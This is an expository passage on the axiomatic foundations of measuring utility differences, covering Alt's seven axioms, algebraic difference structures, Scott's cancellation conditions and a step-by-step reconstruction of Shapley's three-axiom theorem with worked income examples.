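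The wine drinker with the bonus for a full dozen shows how this can fail. Her utility is 29 for 24 bottles and 0 for none, so the midpoint would need a utility of 14.5. No quantity gives her that utility, because her utility jumps from 12 to 17.

We choose two baskets that do not tie and give the worse one the value 0 and the better one the value 1. Their midpoint gets ½, and further midpoints get ¼, ¾, and so on. To extend the scale upwards, we look for a basket as far above the basket at 1 as that basket is above the one at 0, and give it the value 2. If the person's utility levels off before that point, no such basket exists, and we try for 1½ or 1¼ instead. The same procedure extends the scale below 0. For someone whose utility rises with the square root of income, with 0 at no income and 1 at an income of 100, the value ½ falls at 25, ¾ at 56.25, and 2 at 400.

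This only makes sense if half-steps are equal throughout the scale. Let a, b, c, d and e be the baskets at 0, ½, 1, 1½ and 2. By construction, [b,a] = [c,b], [d,c] = [e,d] and [e,c] = [c,a]. If [d,c] > [b,a], then [e,d] > [c,b], and axiom V gives [e,c] > [c,a], which contradicts the choice of e. The opposite inequality fails in the same way, so the half-steps are equal. The same argument shows that all quarter-steps are equal, and all eighth-steps. So differences between the assigned numbers match the person's ranking of changes, at least for baskets on the scale.

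Every other basket gets the number that separates the scale values below it from those above it. Axiom VII ensures that no basket lies infinitely far above or below the scale, and that two baskets get different numbers if the person strictly prefers one to the other. Alt omitted the proof of the second point for brevity, though readers might want that proof most. By continuity, the match between differences and rankings then extends from the scale to all baskets.

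### Which axioms follow from the others

Alt called the axioms necessary and sufficient, and said that III to VII do not follow from I and II. The seven are not all independent, though he did not claim that they were. Hosoya complains that they are too numerous, partly redundant and hard to interpret in economic terms.

Axiom I is the easiest to remove, because it follows from II and IV. For any x, y and z, Axiom II decides how [x,z] compares with [y,z], and IV turns the answer into a ranking of x and y. The part of III that concerns baskets is also redundant. If [x,z] > [y,z] and [y,z] > [w,z], then [x,z] > [w,z] because the ranking of transitions is transitive, and so x ≻ w by IV.

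Much of the second half of IV is also redundant. Suppose x ≻ y, but the step from x to z is at least as great as the step from y to z. One route from y to z passes through x, and another stays at y before moving to z. The first part of the route through x is strictly greater, since [x,y] > [y,y], and the second part is at least as great by assumption. V then gives [z,y] > [z,y], a contradiction. Hosoya derives the whole second half from the consistency, crossover and continuity axioms on a connected set.

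The redundancy of the Archimedean axiom, VII, is more surprising, because the axiom looks like a separate claim about how people value things. Suppose VII failed for gains. Then, starting from some a₀ and a better a₁, we could add equal steps a₂, a₃ and so on forever without coming within one step of some basket z. Hosoya shows that this is impossible, as follows.

- The preference is continuous and the baskets form a connected, separable set, so by the Eilenberg–Debreu theorem there is a continuous ordinal utility function v.
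- The numbers v(aₖ) keep rising but never pass v(z), so they have a least upper bound. Because v leaves no gaps, some basket z* has exactly that utility.
- Let w be the midpoint between a₀ and z*. Since w is worse than z*, some aₖ is better than w.
- Going from a₀ to aₖ is then a greater improvement than going from aₖ to z*. Another k equal steps, which repeat the first improvement, must lead beyond z*, although no member of the chain is better than z*.

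Hosoya's argument assumes consistency, crossover and continuity. It also works with Alt's axioms IV, V and VI, where V ensures that the second k steps are as great an improvement as the first. Among divisible baskets, anyone who breaks VII therefore also breaks another axiom. The person who puts all bread before any wine fits this result, since she breaks both VII and VI, the latter because her preference between baskets is not continuous.

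Axiom VII does not follow from I to VI when goods are indivisible. If the same person chooses among whole loaves and whole bottles, a sequence of baskets can converge only by becoming constant, so VI holds trivially. Her ranking of changes also satisfies I to V. But it violates VII and has no real-valued difference representation, because a loaf would have to be worth more than any number of bottles. The redundancy of VII therefore depends on the set of baskets as well as on the other axioms.

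Christian Seidl and Ulrich Schmidt returned to Alt's theorem in 1997, in an article on Pareto's views about comparing utility. According to Hosoya, they elaborated the result but again used more conditions than necessary, since some follow from others. By then, Shapley had already shown that three axioms are enough for alternatives along a line. A list like Alt's states separately the assumptions about ordering, additivity and the size of steps that a shorter list leaves to be derived, which someone who wants to test them on people may prefer.

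### Alt's reply to the debate of the 1930s

Alt presented his work as a continuation of Lange's, which contained axioms I and II, a proof of uniqueness for differentiable utility functions, and a sketch of an existence proof. He argued that Lange's existence proof could not have been more than a sketch, because axioms III to VII are necessary and do not follow from I and II. He distinguished his concern with the logic from the aim of Frisch's later work and the articles it inspired, which offered practical methods for measuring utility but mostly did not state their assumptions exactly or in full.

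Phelps Brown had objected that Lange tacitly assumed the ranking of transitions has certain properties of numbers. Alt agreed completely, and said these were the kind of properties that axioms III to VII describe. He disagreed with Phelps Brown's conclusion that no assumption about the consumer's experience can make utility measurable, and hoped that his theorem had refuted it.

Bernardelli had made a different distinction, between measuring the satisfaction that a good gives and merely assigning it a measurable quantity, which he called substitutive measurement. He thought that the first was impossible and that I and II guaranteed the second. Alt pointed out that I and II are not enough to guarantee the second. On the first, he replied that from another standpoint the distinction is unnecessary, because every measurement in science or daily life is substitutive. On this view, a thermometer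 also only assigns numbers that match what happens when bodies exchange heat.

Alt was less confident about the evidence for his axioms. Axiom I rests on observation, because trades can show how a person ranks baskets. The parts of III to VII that concern only baskets could be tested in the same way, although he knew of no such tests. He thought it was still an open question whether experience can reveal the ranking of transitions that II assumes. If it can, the remaining axioms become empirical claims, and the results decide whether utility is measurable. He ended by writing that he had well-founded hope of a positive answer soon, but did not say what it was based on. The theorem is therefore conditional, and the dispute shifts from whether utility has a magnitude to whether people rank transitions and whether those rankings obey V.

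### Reception

English-language writers long overlooked the article. An English translation appeared only in 1971, in *Preferences, Utility and Demand*, which John Chipman edited with Leonid Hurwicz, Marcel Richter and Hugo Sonnenschein. As late as 2020, Caldini's introduction to a theorem on the same question credited the original axiomatisation to Frisch and the later work to Patrick Suppes, Muriel Winet and Shapley, without mentioning Alt.

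Hosoya has done the most to restore credit to Alt. He calls a ranking of transitions "Alt's system" and regards Alt's theory as the oldest account of when a utility function can represent preferences. In *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (Hosoya 2023), he traces a line of work from Alt through the 1971 volume *Foundations of Measurement* to Shapley. He also uses the name "Alt's utility function" for a utility that measures the intensity of improvements, to distinguish it from one that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory derives from choices between lotteries.

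## Axiom systems without continuity: difference structures

Alt's scale needed a midpoint between any two baskets. He derived its existence from two topological assumptions, that the set of baskets is connected and that rankings are preserved in limits. The algebraic approach drops topology and directly assumes that the needed alternatives exist. Such an assumption is called a solvability axiom because it guarantees that an equation has a solution. For example, the midpoint of x and y is the s that solves [x,s] = [s,y]. These axioms don't involve nearness, so they can apply to whole loaves or examination grades as well as to divisible goods. But the Archimedean property, which Alt could have derived from continuity, has to be an axiom again.

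### Suppes and Winet's eleven axioms

In *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, Suppes and Winet (1955) cited Lange and Frisch but not Alt. They believed nobody had yet axiomatised utility differences as precisely as von Neumann and Morgenstern had axiomatised choices between lotteries.

They ranked gaps between alternatives, and a gap has a size but no direction. The functions u and −u give every gap the same size, so a ranking of gaps cannot show which alternative is better. Suppes and Winet therefore started from two relations, a preference between alternatives and a ranking of gaps. Their axioms do five jobs:

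- Four axioms make both relations complete and transitive.
- Three tie gaps to alternatives. The gap between x and y equals the gap between y and x. Swapping an alternative for one that ties with it changes no comparison of gaps. If y lies strictly between x and z, the gap between x and y is smaller than the gap between x and z.
- One lets gaps add. Suppose y lies between x and z, and w lies between u and v. If the gaps from x to y and from y to z are no greater than those from u to w and from w to v, respectively, then the gap from x to z is no greater than the gap from u to v.
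- Two supply alternatives. Any two alternatives have a midpoint. And if one gap is smaller than the gap between u and v, some t strictly between u and v is at least that far from u.
- One is Archimedean. Some whole number of equal steps divides any gap into parts no greater than a given smaller gap, as long as the smaller gap is not zero.

Suppes and Winet derived a cardinal utility from these axioms. Its values rank the alternatives, and its absolute differences rank the gaps between them. In the proof, they take one gap as the unit, halve it repeatedly, and count at each stage how many of the equal parts are needed to cover the gap being measured. This count, divided by the number of parts in the unit, converges to a limit, which they take as the size of the gap.

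The midpoint axiom makes this easy and is also the most demanding of the eleven. Two alternatives that do not tie must have a midpoint, which must have a midpoint with each of them, and so on, so the set of alternatives is infinite. Suppes and Winet defended the axiom with laboratory practice. Psychologists had asked subjects to pick the tone halfway between two others, and experiments at Stanford had located midpoints in utility using gambles. This is good evidence for tones and sums of money, which can vary by any amount, but it does not support the axiom in the experiment Suppes and Winet proposed, where a housewife trades among six household appliances. That method fits what Baccelli and Mongin call choice-based cardinalism. Suppes and Winet conceded that six items cannot satisfy the axioms, and expected longer lists to come closer to satisfying them.

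### From gaps to transitions

Suppes soon returned to the problem with the logician Dana Scott. In *Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement*, Scott and Suppes (1958) ranked changes with a direction, as Alt had, and needed only eight axioms. They kept the midpoints but replaced the axiom for adding gaps with a rule for exchanging alternatives. Together with Reversal, the rule amounts to swapping the inner alternatives y and z, so that if [x,y] ≥ [z,w], then [x,z] ≥ [y,w]. The rule holds whenever a difference representation exists, because u(x) − u(y) ≥ u(z) − u(w) and u(x) − u(z) ≥ u(y) − u(w) are the same inequality rearranged.

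Concatenation follows from exchange and transitivity. Suppose [x,y] ≥ [x′,y′] and [y,z] ≥ [y′,z′]. Exchange gives [x,x′] ≥ [y,y′] and [y,y′] ≥ [z,z′]. By transitivity, [x,x′] ≥ [z,z′], and a second exchange gives [x,z] ≥ [x′,z′].

The standard algebraic system dates from 1971, when David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Suppes and Amos Tversky published the first volume of *Foundations of Measurement*. They called an intensity ordering an algebraic difference structure if it satisfies five axioms:

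1. Weak order.
2. Reversal, as in Gerasimou's theorem: the greater a gain, the greater the loss from undoing it.
3. Concatenation, in the form just derived.
4. Solvability: if [x,y] ≥ [z,w] ≥ [x,x], there are alternatives s and t with [x,s] = [z,w] = [t,y].
5. Archimedean: every strictly bounded standard sequence is finite.

When the improvement from y to x is larger than the improvement from w to z, solvability requires the set to contain an alternative exactly the smaller improvement below x, and another exactly the smaller improvement above y. It does not require midpoints. For someone whose utility is the square root of income, going from 0 to 100 is worth 10 and going from 25 to 49 is worth 2. Solvability then requires the set to contain the incomes 64, whose utility is 2 below that of 100, and 4, whose utility is 2 above that of 0.

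The fifth axiom rules out an infinite chain of equal steps that stays between two fixed alternatives. The other four axioms are not enough without it. The person who puts all bread before any wine satisfies those four if she can also owe wine, because some combination of loaves and bottles then supplies whatever step solvability requires, but no real-valued function represents her ranking.

Krantz and his colleagues proved that every algebraic difference structure has a difference representation, unique up to a positive affine transformation. The idea is to measure improvements as we measure length with a ruler. Solvability lets us lay copies of a small improvement end to end inside a larger one, Concatenation ensures that the count is the same wherever we start, and the Archimedean axiom ensures that the count is finite. If there is a smallest improvement, every other improvement is a whole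 number of copies of it. If there is none, we can use smaller and smaller steps to determine the ratio of any two improvements as closely as we like. Hosoya criticizes both this list of axioms and Alt's for being too long and not independent.

The theorem's utility function need not be continuous. Suppose a person can hand in a letter at any time of day, the only collection is at noon, and she cares only about how long the letter waits. At one minute to noon the wait is one minute, but at noon exactly she has just missed the collection and the wait is 24 hours. Let her utility be minus the waiting time in hours. Over the day it takes every value from −24 up to, but not including, 0, so there is a time of day for every value that solvability requires, and all five axioms hold. But her utility jumps at noon, and so does every other difference representation of her ranking, since they are all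 affine transformations of one another.

The axioms cannot exclude this, because they do not specify which times are close together. To get a continuous utility function, we also have to assume something about closeness. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, proved that on a connected space it is enough for the ordering to be continuous, which the letter-writer's ordering is not.

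### Necessary and structural axioms

Some of these axioms are necessary, meaning that every intensity ordering with a difference representation satisfies them. The others are structural. They are not necessary, but they ensure that the set of alternatives is rich enough for the proof. For example, three jobs with utilities 0, 1 and 3 have a difference representation but violate solvability, which requires a job with utility 2 because the step from 1 to 3 is greater than the step from 0 to 1. If a person's judgments violate a necessary axiom, utility differences do not describe that person. A violation of a structural axiom shows only that the theorem does not apply to this set of alternatives.

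| What the axiom assumes | Suppes and Winet | Scott and Suppes | Krantz and colleagues | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and transitive rankings | 4 axioms | 2 axioms | 1 axiom | Necessary |
| Effect of reversing a change | Gap unchanged | Reversal | Reversal | Necessary |
| Ties are interchangeable | Yes | Yes | Derived | Necessary |
| A part is smaller than the whole | Yes | Derived | Derived | Necessary |
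| Improvements add | Adjacent gaps | Exchange | Concatenation | Necessary |
| Midpoints exist | Yes | Yes | Not assumed | Structural |
| Other intermediate alternatives exist | Yes | Yes | Solvability | Structural |
| No infinitely large improvements | By equal division | By equal division | By bounded sequences | See below |

Whether the Archimedean axiom is necessary or structural depends on its wording. Krantz and his colleagues require only that every bounded chain of equal steps be finite. Any difference representation guarantees this, so their version is necessary. The two earlier versions require that a chain exist that divides the gap between two alternatives into equal parts. If two jobs have utilities 0 and 1 and no third job lies between them, both versions fail even though a representation exists, so they are structural.

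### Finite sets

Solvability nearly always fails in real experiments because they use finite sets of alternatives. If two neighbouring levels of a finite set were further apart than another two, solvability would require an alternative between them, so they would not be neighbours. A finite set therefore satisfies all five axioms only when its levels are equally spaced.

The loss of uniqueness is less serious. With n steps between neighbouring levels, the ordering of utility differences fixes the ratios of the steps only if it contains n − 1 independent ties, because strict comparisons still hold after small enough changes in the utilities. For example, the utilities 0, 1, 2 and 4 have three steps and exactly the two independent ties required. *Unique finite difference measurement* (1988) studies the combinatorics of such ties.

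The existence of a difference representation is harder to guarantee. Gerasimou counts 96 orderings of four alternatives that satisfy Concatenation but have no difference representation. Exchange eliminates exactly those 96, because it requires the comparison of [a,b] with [c,d] to agree with the comparison of [a,c] with [b,d]. This result does not establish that a few more rules of this kind would guarantee a representation for finite sets of every size.

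### Why no finite list of rules is enough

Scott and Suppes proved that this hope cannot be met. Their theorem concerns universal axioms, which require a condition to hold for all x, y, z and so on, but never require that some alternative exist. Transitivity, Reversal, exchange and Concatenation are all universal. Such an axiom mentions a fixed number of alternatives, so we can check it by looking at groups of that size, such as triples for transitivity.

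They built on an example by the statistician Herman Rubin, which has ten alternatives in two groups of five. The numbers below come from their general construction.

| | Lower five | Upper five |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | a, b, c, d, e | p, q, r, s, t |
| Positions | 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 | 1024, 1032, 1034, 1050, 1054 |
| Steps between neighbours | 2, 4, 8, 16 | 8, 2, 16, 4 |
| Whole climb | 30 | 30 |

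The person ranks changes by the difference in position, with one exception. The two whole climbs cover the same difference in position, but she ranks [t,p] above [e,a] and, as exchange then requires, [t,e] above [p,a]. This ordering has no difference representation, because each step in the lower group ties with a step in the upper group, which would make the two climbs equal in any representation.

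Although the full set of ten alternatives is not representable, every set of nine is. If we remove a, e, p or t, the offending comparison disappears and the positions themselves serve as utilities. If we remove c, we subtract 1 from every position above 7. The lower climb then measures 29 and the upper one still measures 30, which agrees with her judgement, and no other comparison changes because the positions are so widely spread. The same method works for b and d, and for q, r and s we add 1 instead. The scrambled order of the steps is essential, because if equal steps came in the same order in both groups, we could join them two at a time by Concatenation and reach a contradiction.

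Scott and Suppes constructed a similar set for every even number of alternatives from ten upwards. It follows that no finite list of universal axioms characterises the finite orderings with a difference representation. If there were such a list, its longest axiom would mention some number k of alternatives. In any of their sets with more than k members, every group of k alternatives has a representation and so satisfies the axioms. Since no axiom involves more than k alternatives, the whole set would also satisfy them, yet it has no representation.

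The theorem does not rule out a finite list of axioms in which some assert that alternatives exist. Scott and Suppes conjectured a general principle of logic that would have ruled out such a list too, but William Tait refuted it in 1959.

### Scott's cancellation conditions

In 1964 Scott gave the infinite list. The rule behind it comes from adding inequalities. A comparison [x,y] ≥ [z,w] requires u(x) + u(w) ≥ u(y) + u(z). Take any finite collection of such comparisons, and for each one put x and w on a left-hand pile and y and z on a right-hand pile. If every alternative appears equally often in both piles, the two sums are equal, and no comparison in the collection can be strict. Each pattern that balances in this way gives one cancellation condition. The ten alternatives violate this one:

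If [b,a] ≥ [r,q], [c,b] ≥ [t,s], [d,c] ≥ [q,p] and [e,d] ≥ [s,r], then [e,a] ≥ [t,p].

Exchange is a cancellation condition with two comparisons, and Concatenation is one with three.

Scott proved that a complete ranking of transitions on a finite set has a difference representation if and only if it satisfies every cancellation condition. The conditions are sufficient because of Farkas's lemma, which *Fourier-Motzkin Elimination, Farkas' Lemma, and Cancellation* proves for rational numbers by eliminating one unknown at a time. By this lemma, either a finite system of linear inequalities has a solution or some combination of the inequalities adds up to a contradiction. Here the unknowns are the utilities, and the contradictory combinations are collections of comparisons that balance but include a strict one.

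The list is infinite, but any particular set of data needs only a finite check. Adams and Fagot (1956), in *A Model of Riskless Choice*, had already described a procedure for a closely related problem. They asked subjects to play an employer choosing between candidates for an executive post, described by four levels of intelligence and four levels of ability to handle people, which gave 16 candidates and 120 pairs. They hypothesized that each level has a utility and that a candidate's utility is the sum of the utilities of his two levels. Their procedure determines whether any such utilities fit a given set of choices. A transition also has two components, an end point worth u(x) and a starting point worth −u(y), so the algebra is the same. The result applies only to the alternatives tested. Nine of the ten above would pass, but all ten together would fail.

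### Wakker's comparison of the two approaches

On a connected set, a continuous ordering that satisfies the necessary axioms also satisfies solvability and the Archimedean axiom. The algebraic theorem therefore applies wherever the topological one does, and Wakker shows with examples from Krantz and his colleagues that it applies more widely. If the alternatives are the rational numbers and u(x) = x, all five axioms hold. No topology can make this set connected and u continuous, because u would then have to take every value between any two of its values, and it takes only rational values. The algebraic approach also does not require separability. It lacked a proof that the utility function is continuous when the ordering is, until Wakker supplied one after discovering that an earlier article of his had wrongly credited Krantz and his colleagues with the proof.

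Wakker also asked what each approach commits us to when we test it. No finite set of observations can refute solvability or continuity alone, because the missing alternatives might be among those we did not offer. But these assumptions can add empirical content to the other axioms, as his example shows. A person ranks combinations of three attributes, each at level −1, 0 or 1, and her ranking of all 27 combinations satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence between the attributes. She is indifferent between (−1,0,0) and (0,−1,0), and between (1,−1,0) and (−1,1,0). If utility were a sum over attributes, adding the two equations would give a tie between (1,0,0) and (0,1,0), but she strictly prefers (1,0,0). So the data refute the axioms taken together, although they refute none of them separately. The ten alternatives are a similar example for difference structures, since they satisfy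 weak order, Reversal and Concatenation, but no enlargement of the set could satisfy all five axioms.

Wakker preferred the algebraic approach partly because it locates the problem more precisely. In his setting the Archimedean axiom adds nothing testable, so the hidden testable content lies in solvability, whereas continuity mixes the two. He noted, though, that Louis Narens had found a system in which an Archimedean axiom does add testable content. In 1988 Gebhard Fuhrken and Marcel Richter instead assumed all the cancellation conditions together with a form of continuity. The continuity assumption is then only technical, but nobody can test an infinite list of conditions in full.

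Wakker knew of no experiments on whether continuity or solvability is the more natural assumption, so he offered only a personal opinion. He found solvability closer to intuition than connectedness, and continuity appealing where the alternatives have a natural distance. Incomes have such a distance, so the two approaches differ little for them. For jobs or household appliances, solvability is at least a definite claim, but it is usually false, so only the cancellation conditions provide a full test.

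## Shapley's three axioms and the proof

When the alternatives are a range of incomes, continuity implies solvability and the Archimedean axiom, so the rule for adding improvements need only cover equal improvements. In this setting, Shapley's RAND Corporation report *Cardinal utility from intensity comparisons* (1975) derives a cardinal utility from three axioms. Forty years later, Qin and Shubik (2015) still called the report "relatively unknown" in *A note on uncertainty and perception concerning measurable utility*.

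### The theorem

Shapley's alternatives form a convex set D of real numbers, which means that D contains every number between any two of its members. The incomes from 0 to 100 form such a set, and so do all incomes above 0 with no upper limit. Larger numbers are better. The person also has an intensity ordering, a weak order on the transitions between members of D, which satisfies three axioms:

- **Consistency:** x ≥ y exactly when [x,z] ≥ [y,z], for every z.
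- **Crossover:** [x,y] = [z,w] exactly when [x,z] = [y,w].
- **Continuity:** the set of quadruples (x,y,z,w) with [x,y] ≥ [z,w] is closed.

Shapley proved that the ordering then has a continuous, increasing difference representation u, which is unique up to a positive affine transformation.

The theorem also applies to baskets of goods, even though D contains only numbers. Qin and Shubik explain that Shapley took D to be the range of an ordinal utility function. We can therefore replace each basket with its ordinal utility, as long as these utilities fill an interval. It does not matter which ordinal utility function we use. For example, if we relabel every income x as x², the person's answers stay the same, and the axioms still hold because squares and square roots are continuous.

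Suppose a woman's income can be anything from 0 to 100. She compares changes in income as if her utility were √x, but we don't know that. We hear only her comparisons, for example that going from 0 to 50 is a greater improvement than going from 50 to 100. The proof shows how to recover the function from these comparisons.

### What the axioms require

Consistency, the first half of Alt's axiom IV, is the condition that if two changes both start from z, the one with the better end point is the better change. It is necessary because subtracting u(z) from both u(x) and u(y) does not change which is larger.

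Crossover requires that when two changes are equally great, their starting points are as far apart as their end points. For the woman in the example, going from 9 to 36 ties with going from 25 to 64, since each adds 3 to the square root. The starting incomes, 9 and 25, must then be as far apart in her judgement as the final incomes, 36 and 64, and each pair does differ by 2 in square roots. Crossover is Scott and Suppes's exchange rule restricted to ties, and it is necessary for the same reason.

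A simple rule for comparing raises can violate the crossover axiom. Suppose a man scores a raise by adding the amount to ten times the proportional increase. Going from 10 to 20 scores 10 + 10 = 20, and going from 40 to 56 scores 16 + 4 = 20, so the two raises tie. By crossover, going from 10 to 40 should then tie with going from 20 to 56, but the first scores 30 + 30 = 60 and the second 36 + 18 = 54. Someone who feels every loss twice as strongly as the matching gain can still satisfy crossover, because doubling all the losses leaves the ranking of transitions unchanged.

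Continuity rules out sudden reversals. The woman regards going from 0 to x as a greater improvement than going from 25 to 100 if x is above 25, and as a smaller one if x is below 25. As x approaches 25 from above, continuity gives [25,0] ≥ [100,25], and as x approaches from below, it gives the opposite inequality. She must therefore regard the two changes as equal improvements when x is 25. Continuity is necessary for a continuous u because weak inequalities between utility differences, like those between utilities, still hold in the limit.

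### Staying put, and changes in between

Caldini extended Shapley's proof to a wider class of sets while keeping its plan, and Hosoya proved a similar theorem with somewhat different lemmas. On a line, their arguments reduce to the following steps. If D has only one member, any constant function works, so assume it has at least two.

First, staying at any level ties with staying at any other. Every transition ties with itself, so [x,y] = [x,y], and crossover turns this into [x,x] = [y,y]. For the woman, staying at 10 therefore ties with staying at 90. By consistency, [x,y] ranks above staying put when x > y and below it when x < y, so every gain ranks above every loss.

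The next step is to show that intermediate transitions exist. If [x₂,y] ≥ [z,w] ≥ [x₁,y], then exactly one x₃ satisfies [x₃,y] = [z,w], and it lies between x₁ and x₂. The set of all x in D with [x,y] ≥ [z,w] contains x₂, and the set of all x in D with [z,w] ≥ [x,y] contains x₁. Both sets are closed, by continuity, and together they cover D. Since D is connected, they share a member x₃, which satisfies the equation. By consistency, x₃ lies between x₁ and x₂ and is the only solution.

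For example, suppose we want the income that improves on 25 as much as 9 improves on 0. Going from 25 to 100 is a greater improvement than going from 0 to 9, and staying at 25 is no improvement, so such an income exists. The woman tells us that 60 is too low and 70 is too high, and further questions narrow the answer to 64.

Consistency also holds in the second argument. If y > x, then [z,x] > [z,y] for every z, so a better starting point means a smaller improvement. Alt assumed this as the second half of his axiom IV. Hosoya and Caldini derive it by contradiction. Suppose y > x but [z,y] ≥ [z,x]. There are two cases.

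- If z ≥ y, then [z,y] ≥ [z,x] > [y,y], because going from x to z is a gain. So some w between y and z satisfies [w,y] = [z,x]. Crossover gives [w,z] = [y,x]. But [w,z] is not a gain, since w ≤ z, and [y,x] is a gain.
- If z < y, then [x,x] > [z,y] ≥ [z,x], because going from y to z is a loss. So some w between z and x satisfies [w,x] = [z,y]. Crossover gives [w,z] = [x,y]. But [w,z] is not a loss, since w ≥ z, and [x,y] is a loss.

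Suppose the woman regarded going from an income of 36 to 100 as at least as great an improvement as going from 16 to 100. Then for some income w, at most 100, going from 36 to w would be exactly as great an improvement as going from 16 to 100. By crossover, going from 100 to w would tie with going from 16 to 36. Since w is at most 100, a fall in income, or no change, would tie with a rise.

With this result, the closed-set argument also works for starting points, so if [y,x₁] ≥ [z,w] ≥ [y,x₂], then some x₃ satisfies [y,x₃] = [z,w]. Together, the two versions give the solvability axiom of Krantz and his colleagues, which is a lemma here.

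### The rules for adding improvements

The full exchange rule, by which [x,y] ≥ [z,w] implies [x,z] ≥ [y,w], follows from the three axioms. Suppose [x,y] ≥ [z,w].

- If x ≥ z and y ≤ w, then [x,z] is not a loss and [y,w] is not a gain, so [x,z] ≥ [y,w].
- If x < z, then [x,y] ≥ [z,w] > [x,w], so some y₀ between y and w satisfies [x,y₀] = [z,w]. Crossover gives [x,z] = [y₀,w]. Since y₀ ≥ y, consistency gives [y₀,w] ≥ [y,w].
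- If x ≥ z and y > w, then [x,y] ≥ [z,w] > [z,y], so some x₀ between z and x satisfies [x₀,y] = [z,w]. Crossover gives [x₀,z] = [y,w], and [x,z] ≥ [x₀,z] because x ≥ x₀.

For example, the woman regards going from 16 to 64 as a greater improvement than going from 49 to 100. Exchange then implies that falling from 100 to 64 is no worse for her than falling from 49 to 16.

Concatenation follows from exchange and transitivity, as it does in Scott and Suppes's system. Reversal, the condition that [x,y] ≥ [z,w] implies [w,z] ≥ [y,x], also follows. Suppose it fails, so that [x,y] ≥ [z,w] but [y,x] > [w,z]. Exchange turns the first comparison into [x,z] ≥ [y,w] and the second into [y,w] ≥ [x,z], so [y,w] = [x,z]. Crossover then gives [y,x] = [w,z], a contradiction.

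Alt and Krantz's group each assumed a form of Concatenation. Hosoya guessed that deriving it from the three axioms would require a later step of the proof, in which points on the utility scale approximate every alternative, but the argument above needs only the intermediate transitions.

### Midpoints

For any x < z, there is exactly one y with [y,x] = [z,y], and it lies between x and z. It exists by Alt's argument from two overlapping closed sets. It is unique because raising y makes the change from x to y a greater improvement and the change from y to z a smaller one. Shapley thus proves as a lemma that midpoints exist, which Suppes and Winet assume as an axiom.

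To find the midpoint of 0 and 100, we can start with 50. The woman regards going from 0 to 50 as a greater improvement than going from 50 to 100, so the midpoint lies below 50. At 20 she gives the opposite answer, so it lies above 20. With further questions we can narrow the range towards 25, where both steps add 5 to the square root, although the lower step is 25 in money and the upper step is 75.

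### A ruler of equal steps

We start a standard sequence with two members a₀ < a₁ of D. Given aₖ, if some x in D satisfies [x,aₖ] ≥ [a₁,a₀], then [a₁,a₀] lies between [aₖ,aₖ] and [x,aₖ], so there is an aₖ₊₁ with [aₖ₊₁,aₖ] = [a₁,a₀]. If no such x exists, the sequence stops. We extend the sequence downwards from a₀ in the same way.

If a₀ = 0 and a₁ = 1, the woman's sequence is 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on up to 100, in ten steps. The steps add 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19 in money, but she ranks them all equal. If a₁ = 16 instead, the sequence is 0, 16, 64, and it stops there because the next step would end at 144.

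Longer transitions are also equally great when they contain the same number of steps. Since [aᵢ₊₁,aᵢ] = [aⱼ₊₁,aⱼ], crossover gives [aᵢ₊₁,aⱼ₊₁] = [aᵢ,aⱼ], so moving both ends of a transition up by one step leaves it equally great. Doing this k times gives [aᵢ₊ₖ,aⱼ₊ₖ] = [aᵢ,aⱼ], and using crossover again gives [aᵢ₊ₖ,aᵢ] = [aⱼ₊ₖ,aⱼ]. On the woman's scale, for example, going from 0 to 9 is as great an improvement as going from 49 to 100, because both are three steps.

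The sequence must eventually pass any given member b of D, unless it stops because no further step fits. Suppose it went on forever without passing b. The numbers aₖ would increase but never exceed b, so they would converge to some a. Since a lies between a₀ and b, it belongs to D. Each step satisfies [aₖ₊₁,aₖ] ≥ [a₁,a₀], and both aₖ₊₁ and aₖ converge to a, so continuity gives [a,a] ≥ [a₁,a₀]. This is impossible, because staying put is worth the same at every point and the move from a₀ to a₁ is a strict improvement. The same argument works for steps downwards.

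A man might regard each halving of his shortfall from 100 as an equally great improvement. His sequence starts 0, 50, 75, 87.5 and approaches 100. If his possible incomes include 100, he violates continuity, because staying at 100 would have to be at least as great an improvement as going from 0 to 50. If they include only amounts below 100, his sequence eventually passes each of them, and he can satisfy all three axioms, with a utility that has no upper bound.

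This result gives Alt's Archimedean axiom. For any x above a₀, let aₖ be the last member of the sequence not above x. If [x,aₖ] were at least as great as [a₁,a₀], another step would fit between aₖ and x, so x must be less than one step above aₖ. Hosoya used an ordinal utility function to prove this for more general sets, but on a line the alternatives are already numbers and have the limits the proof needs.

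Shapley's three axioms imply all five axioms of an algebraic difference structure, so the theorem of Krantz and his colleagues gives a difference representation. Shapley's proof instead constructs u directly, and the construction also shows that u is continuous.

### Halving the steps

Set u(a₀) = 0 and u(a₁) = 1. We can think of the standard sequence as a ruler, ruler 0, with a₀ at mark 0, a₁ at mark 1, and negative marks below a₀. To make ruler 1, build the sequence again using the step from a₀ to the midpoint of a₀ and a₁. For ruler 2, use the step from a₀ to the midpoint of a₀ and mark 1 of ruler 1, and so on.

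Every mark of a ruler must also be a mark of the next one. Let g be the old mark 1 and h the new one, so [h,a₀] = [g,h]. Let s and t be neighbouring marks on the old ruler, with t above s, and suppose s is also on the new ruler. The old step from s to t is greater than a new step, so the new ruler has a mark m between s and t, with [m,s] = [h,a₀]. We need to show that the next new step ends at t.

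- Since [t,s] = [g,a₀], crossover gives [t,g] = [s,a₀].
- Since [m,s] = [h,a₀], crossover gives [m,h] = [s,a₀].
- Hence [t,g] = [m,h], and crossover gives [t,m] = [g,h].

Because h is the midpoint, [g,h] is exactly one new step, so t is the next mark. This argument, starting from a₀, covers every old mark above a₀, and a mirror-image argument covers the marks below.

Mark 2p of each new ruler is therefore mark p of the previous one. We can give mark p of ruler n the value p/2ⁿ without contradiction, since 2p/2ⁿ⁺¹ is the same number. Fractions whose denominators are powers of 2 are called dyadic.

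For the woman, let a₀ = 0 and a₁ = 100. The first halving adds 25. The second adds 6.25 and 56.25, which are the midpoints of 0 and 25 and of 25 and 100. After three halvings the ruler has nine marks:

| Value of u | Income | √x | First appears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Ruler 0 |
| 1/8 | 1.5625 | 1.25 | Ruler 3 |
| 1/4 | 6.25 | 2.5 | Ruler 2 |
| 3/8 | 14.0625 | 3.75 | Ruler 3 |
| 1/2 | 25 | 5 | Ruler 1 |
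| 5/8 | 39.0625 | 6.25 | Ruler 3 |
| 3/4 | 56.25 | 7.5 | Ruler 2 |
| 7/8 | 76.5625 | 8.75 | Ruler 3 |
| 1 | 100 | 10 | Ruler 0 |

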